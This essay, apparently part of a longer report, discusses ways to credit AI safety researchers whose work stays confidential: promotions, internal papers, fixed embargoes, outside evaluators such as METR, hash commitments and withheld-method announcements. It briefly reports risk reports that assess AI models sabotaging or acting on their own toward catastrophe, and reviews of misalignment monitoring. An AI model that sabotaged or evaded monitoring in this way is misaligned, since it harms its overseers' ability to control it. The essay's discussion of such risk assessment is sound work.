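A company that cannot publish a safety result can still try to give its author some of what a paper would have given her. Four questions help to judge any substitute:

1. Do competent people judge the work, including some who gain nothing by praising it?
2. Is the credit portable, meaning that it counts with other employers?
3. Can somebody check the claim later?
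4. Does the arrangement keep dangerous and commercially sensitive details from leaking?

An ordinary paper does well on the first three criteria but fails the fourth, which is why the company held it back. Most substitutes pass the fourth but do poorly on the other three.

### Rewards inside the company

Many technology companies have a research ladder, a series of grades that lets researchers rise in rank and pay without managing anyone. Secret work can count towards promotion as easily as published work if the people who decide can read it. The promotion committee should include researchers from other teams, since a researcher's own manager may want to please her or may not follow the details of the work.

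Sauermann and Roach found that money can't compensate everyone for not publishing. But extra pay for internal work can keep researchers from favoring publishable work if it is worth as much to them as the public credit they would get for publishing.

A promotion also helps a little when a researcher changes employers, since she can list "senior research scientist" on her CV without revealing any secrets. But the title doesn't show what she did to earn it, and some AI companies call nearly all their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", so outsiders can't tell how senior someone is.

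Internal papers provide a better record. A company can give each one named authors, a date and reviewers from another team. Reviewers can be selective even when papers are secret, and those at the classified *Journal of Defense Research* rejected many. An internal paper also makes the work easier to release later, because nobody has to reconstruct it from old code and memories of meetings. Seminars take less work and may please the author more, since she can watch good colleagues understand what she did.

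A prize can earn researchers recognition outside their company, though it helps only the winners. The company could announce publicly that a researcher had won its annual safety prize for confidential work on monitoring. Other employers would reasonably discount a prize that managers award to their own staff, so the jury should include a few well-known outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

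A serious objection to rewarding researchers well internally is that it makes secrecy easier to sustain. If Apple had kept its AI researchers happy without publishing, it might never have begun to publish, and everyone who later used its papers would have lost out. The scientists who stayed at the nuclear weapons laboratories for decades likewise had little reason to press for openness.

Some work has to stay secret even if the researcher gets no credit for it. For example, it would be unsafe to publish the details of a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons. But this doesn't answer the objection about lost credit when a company only wants to protect its profits or reputation.

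In those cases, the company could charge whoever asks for secrecy. Suppose the product department wants to hold back a training method. The researcher receives a fixed award at once, and the department pays $5,000 into a central research budget for every month the method stays secret. After two years it has paid $120,000, which gives its head a reason to check whether competitors already know the method. The researcher's award must not grow with the delay, or she would also gain from secrecy. A rich company might simply pay, so the scheme would work best for results that nobody has a strong reason to hide, which should also be the easiest for a company to release.

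### Names on public documents

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and what risks they found. System cards and risk reports draw on much work that never becomes a paper, so being named in one can be a researcher's only public credit for a year's effort.

Anthropic has shown how to credit a small team. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The first page names the four authors and the two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who reviewed the report inside the company. Academic journals rarely name their referees, but doing so gives credit for careful criticism, which is a large part of safety work, and lets readers know who is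 responsible if the review was lax.

A name means less on a document with a hundred contributors, because other employers need to know who did what. A company can often describe each person's role without revealing sensitive details. For example, "designed and ran the cyberattack tests" is useful to an interviewer but wouldn't help a hacker. The reader still has to trust the company about the quality of the tests, especially where it has cut the details.

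Companies have a selfish reason not to name the people who built their best safeguards, since rivals could try to recruit them. A better reason is that a hostile government trying to get around a biological weapons safeguard could use the names to decide whose laptop to attack. Researchers on such projects should be able to keep their names off the public version and have the company confirm their role to a particular employer when they apply for a job.

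### A fixed release date and protected time

Some results can be published after a delay. A fixed embargo is much better for the author than an open-ended delay, because she can tell an interviewer when the paper will appear. She also does not have to keep asking for permission, as she would under an ordinary review, because the paper comes out when the embargo ends unless a manager gives written reasons for extending it.

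A longer embargo gives rivals more time to publish first. If a rival has a 5% chance of publishing the same result in any given month, the chance of losing priority is 26% with a six-month embargo and 71% with a two-year embargo. For work on an unreleased model, the company could end the embargo at the model's launch or twelve months after the work is complete, whichever comes first. If the model never launches, the company may have to disguise which model the paper describes. An embargo is unsuitable for instructions for defeating a safeguard that will still be in use when the embargo ends.

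A company can also guarantee its researchers a share of their time, perhaps one day a week, for work they can publish. They would use freely available models for this work, so that their papers could reveal nothing about the company's own. This gives a researcher who works mainly in secret a current public record, and it limits how much publishable work can displace internal work. But it gives her no credit for the rest of her work, which may include her best. The company could also easily break the promise in the month before a launch, so she would need the right to take the lost days afterwards.

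### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can read unpublished work and vouch for it. METR did this in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, gives the report's length as 186 pages, and METR also saw material missing from the public version. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. But it thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and the unpublished examples lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, which someone who had read only the public text would have overrated.

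METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded, partly from non-public material, that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review beside the original, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has an incentive to be polite, but these reviews suggest that METR has resisted that incentive.

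Readers of such a review also need to know how much they are taking on trust. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) listed public evidence separately from evidence that only it had seen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but METR will look foolish if someone later publishes missing material that contradicts it.

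Reviews of this kind give credit to companies but hardly any to individuals. When METR judges whether Anthropic's argument is sound, another employer can't tell from the verdict which Anthropic employee ran the decisive experiment. A favourable review helps everyone on the team about equally, including people who did little, and a harsh one may hurt someone whose own work was excellent.

Evaluators could do more for individual researchers, at little extra risk, by writing references. The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted strong references from people whose judgement they knew, and an evaluator who has spent weeks with a company's private evidence could become such a person. With the company's permission, she could write that a particular researcher's test was the most convincing she had seen, without describing the test. She would have to meet the researchers as well as read what their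 managers sent her. After the dispute at OpenAI over how Tomek Korbak communicated with METR, staff may want written permission before they talk to an evaluator about their own work.

### Anagrams, sealed notes and hashes

None of these arrangements establishes who made a discovery first. Scientists have worried about this for centuries, and some found ways to claim a discovery without disclosing it.

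In the summer of 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope what seemed to be a companion on each side of Saturn. He was not ready to publish, so he sent other astronomers a string of 37 jumbled letters. In November he revealed that they spelled *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, or "I have observed that the highest planet is threefold". By then Johannes Kepler had rearranged the letters into a line of bad Latin greeting two moons of Mars.

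Galileo's letters proved less than he hoped. Saturn is not threefold, and what he had seen were its rings, which his telescope could not show clearly. Kepler's mistake points to a further problem, because a dishonest astronomer could have waited to see which of the two sentences came true before choosing one. (Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877.)

The French Academy of Sciences let scientists deposit sealed notes, which it dated and kept unopened. Antoine Lavoisier used one in November 1772 to protect his finding that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and the academy opened it the following May. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent in a note on random processes in February 1940. He killed himself that June as German troops approached. When the academy opened the note in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated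 part of a theory for which others had since become famous.

A sealed note deposited with an academy contains the whole argument, so readers can eventually judge it. A sealed copy of Clifford Cocks's 1973 report would have helped GCHQ, since in 1997 outsiders had to take the agency's word that its papers were authentic. But the author has to trust the academy not to lose the note or open it early, and an AI company is unlikely to give anyone an unpublished training method, even in a sealed envelope.

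A cryptographic commitment removes that risk, because the document never leaves the company. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. If someone changes a single comma in the file, the hash comes out completely different. A researcher would use it like this:

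1. She writes up her result as a document, *d*, including the names of everyone who contributed.
2. Her computer generates a random string, *r*, of 256 bits, which she stores with the document.
3. She computes *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *d*), the hash of the random string followed by the document.
4. She publishes *c*, and nothing else, somewhere that other people date and archive.
5. When the need for secrecy ends, she releases *r* and *d*. Anyone can recompute the hash and see that it matches *c*.

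The random string stops people from guessing the document's contents from its hash. Suppose the document was one sentence, "The safeguard stopped 940 of 1,000 attacks." A rival who guessed the wording but not the number could hash all 1,001 possible versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. With an unknown random string in front, she would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ strings for each version, which no computer could do.

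The hash also prevents the author from later substituting a different document. To cheat as Galileo might have done, she would need two documents with the same hash, and for SHA-256 the best general method of finding them takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The protection fails if someone finds a much faster method for the hash function she used. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a hash of what they said was their prediction of the next American president. They had used an old function, MD5, to prepare twelve documents with that same hash, each naming a different winner. A careful researcher would therefore publish hashes from two unrelated functions.

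A matching hash proves that whoever published it had that exact document by the date of publication. It doesn't prove that the result is true, since a false result can be hashed too. It doesn't prove that the person did the work alone, or at all, because they could have put their own name on a colleague's report before hashing it. It also doesn't show that the result was useful or that anybody used it.

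Someone could also easily abuse hash commitments by publishing hashes of eight contradictory predictions and later opening only the one that came true. A company can prevent this by numbering its researchers' commitments in a public list, so that readers see the seven unopened ones beside the correct one.

Her employer still has to let her release the document, because the hash proves nothing without it. The hash becomes useful when someone else publishes the same result and the company no longer has a reason for secrecy. She can then show that she had the result eighteen months earlier, though the rival still published first. The hash could also help in a confidential job interview, since a prospective employer who is allowed to read the document can confirm that she didn't write it recently.

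### Proving that a secret result is true

Cryptographers can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof to convince other people that they have a solution without revealing it. Bischoff (2026) reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google used one in March 2026 to announce an algorithm with which a future quantum computer could break a common form of encryption. Google thought the algorithm was too dangerous to publish.

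A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that Google's proof system would also certify false claims. For example, it could "prove" that a quantum computer would break the encryption without performing any logical operations. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

The method could suit a few safety results. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular answer came from a model the developer had committed to in advance. A researcher could use such proofs to show that the alarming transcripts in her report came unedited from the unreleased model. But the claim has to be precise enough for a computer to check, so the method could not prove that a safeguard is "good enough".

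### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A company can also announce a result and withhold the method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the researchers had been testing unreleased models to learn what they could do, which is ordinary safety work. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

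The statement credits the companies and names none of the researchers. Anthropic's copy attributes the discovery to "researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI", while OpenAI's copy reverses the order. Outsiders can't tell which order is right because the discovery dates are secret. Neither company published a hash of its findings with the statement, which would have let its researchers later prove what they knew by that date. A hash published on the day of discovery would have been better evidence of who was first, but it would also have revealed some of the timeline.

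Governments confirmed the discovery. Two days before the companies spoke, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that there had been a "new" and "valid" discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery were for America's National Security Agency. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but could not give all the details yet (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

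This is strong evidence that the finding is real, because the British agency employs capable cryptographers and has no obvious reason to flatter two American companies. But this evidence doesn't show how good the work was. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the American government has identified the affected standards or revealed whether the flaws weaken them slightly or break them completely. Outsiders also can't tell how much the researchers contributed and how much the models did.

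Anthropic had handled another discovery differently a few days earlier. After finding a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards, it showed the mathematics on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained what was new. The attack would matter if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, but against the current standards it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The panel also urged AI companies to share what they had tried and which systems had withstood the attempts. That would give credit for failed attacks, which few journals would publish.

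CIRG's membership shows how hard it is to find judges with no connection to the company. Two members, Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi, co-authored Anthropic's work on proving what a model wrote, which was published that same month. This doesn't make the assessment wrong, and any other cryptographer can dispute it because Anthropic's mathematics is public.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had also described earlier attacks, which did not affect any system then in use. The company withheld its December finding, which made governments hurry. That was sensible security, but it meant that public credit went to the less urgent discoveries. The people behind the December finding, whose names are unknown, may have done the most important work of their careers.

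The announcement also revealed to rivals and hostile governments that there is a weakness to look for, and that it lies outside the mathematics of the newer standards. Prince told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used method, could be at risk. People online guessed at far worse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that an American official felt obliged to say that people did not need to hoard food.

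The companies could have proved more. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that a complete attack is very easy to verify if it runs in a few hours, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The finder could even keep the code private and demonstrate the attack by breaking a key chosen by a sceptic. A more modest speed-up needs a formal proof, and often experts to check that the proof is about the right thing. If the December weaknesses amount to a complete break, a public demonstration would convince everyone but also cause the panic that the companies were trying to avoid.

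### Credit for the five pieces of work

The invented researcher with five pieces of work in one year would need a different remedy for almost every one.

Her cyberattack test only has to wait for the model's launch, so a fixed release date would help her most. She should also publish a hash on the day she finishes. When the university group publishes in the fifth month, she can't claim priority, but she can prove she didn't copy its work.

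Credit for the training method is harder to give. A promotion, an internal paper and perhaps a prize would reward the researcher now. A hash would protect her claim in case a competitor finds the method and her company lets her disclose her work. If neither happens, she will leave with a better job title but won't be able to explain how she earned it.

The researcher who built the classifier needs an outside evaluator who can attack it, see its known gaps and say publicly how well it held up. The company's report should then state that she built it, unless she is concerned that being named would make her a target. A named evaluator who remembers her work would help her more in a job search than the report would.

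The company's lawyer will resist almost any form of credit for the researcher who investigated the deleted records. Even publishing a hash of her report could cause trouble, because it would prove what the company knew and when, and the customer's lawyers might ask to see the report. An internal paper and fair consideration by the promotion committee are probably the best she can get until the dispute is over. After that, the company might publish the technical lesson without naming the customer.

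The comparison of monitoring methods needs no secrecy at all. She just needs a few protected weeks to write it up.

Some of the options work better together. For example, an evaluator can publish the hash of the exact report she read. If the company releases the report years later, readers can check that nobody has changed it.

| Option | Competent judges | Portable | Checkable later | Avoids leaks |
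|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and promotion | Yes, if other teams take part | Slightly, through job titles | No | Yes |
| Internal papers, seminars and prizes | Yes, among staff with access | Slightly; more for a public prize with outside judges | Yes, if the company releases the paper | Yes |
| Named authorship on system cards and risk reports | Partly, since readers see only the public version | Yes, if it states who did what | Only the parts in public | Mostly, but names help recruiters and spies |
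| Embargo with a fixed release date | Yes, after release | Yes, after release | Yes | Only if the secret expires in time |
| Guaranteed time for publishable work | Yes, but not of the secret work | Yes, but not for the secret work | Yes, but not the secret work | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | For the company; for individuals only with a reference | Partly | Yes, if they are discreet |
| Published hash | No | Only once she can reveal the document | Yes, for possession and date | Yes |
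| Announcement without the method | Only people with access | For the company; for individuals only if it names them | Not until the company releases the method | Partly, since rivals learn that there is something to find |
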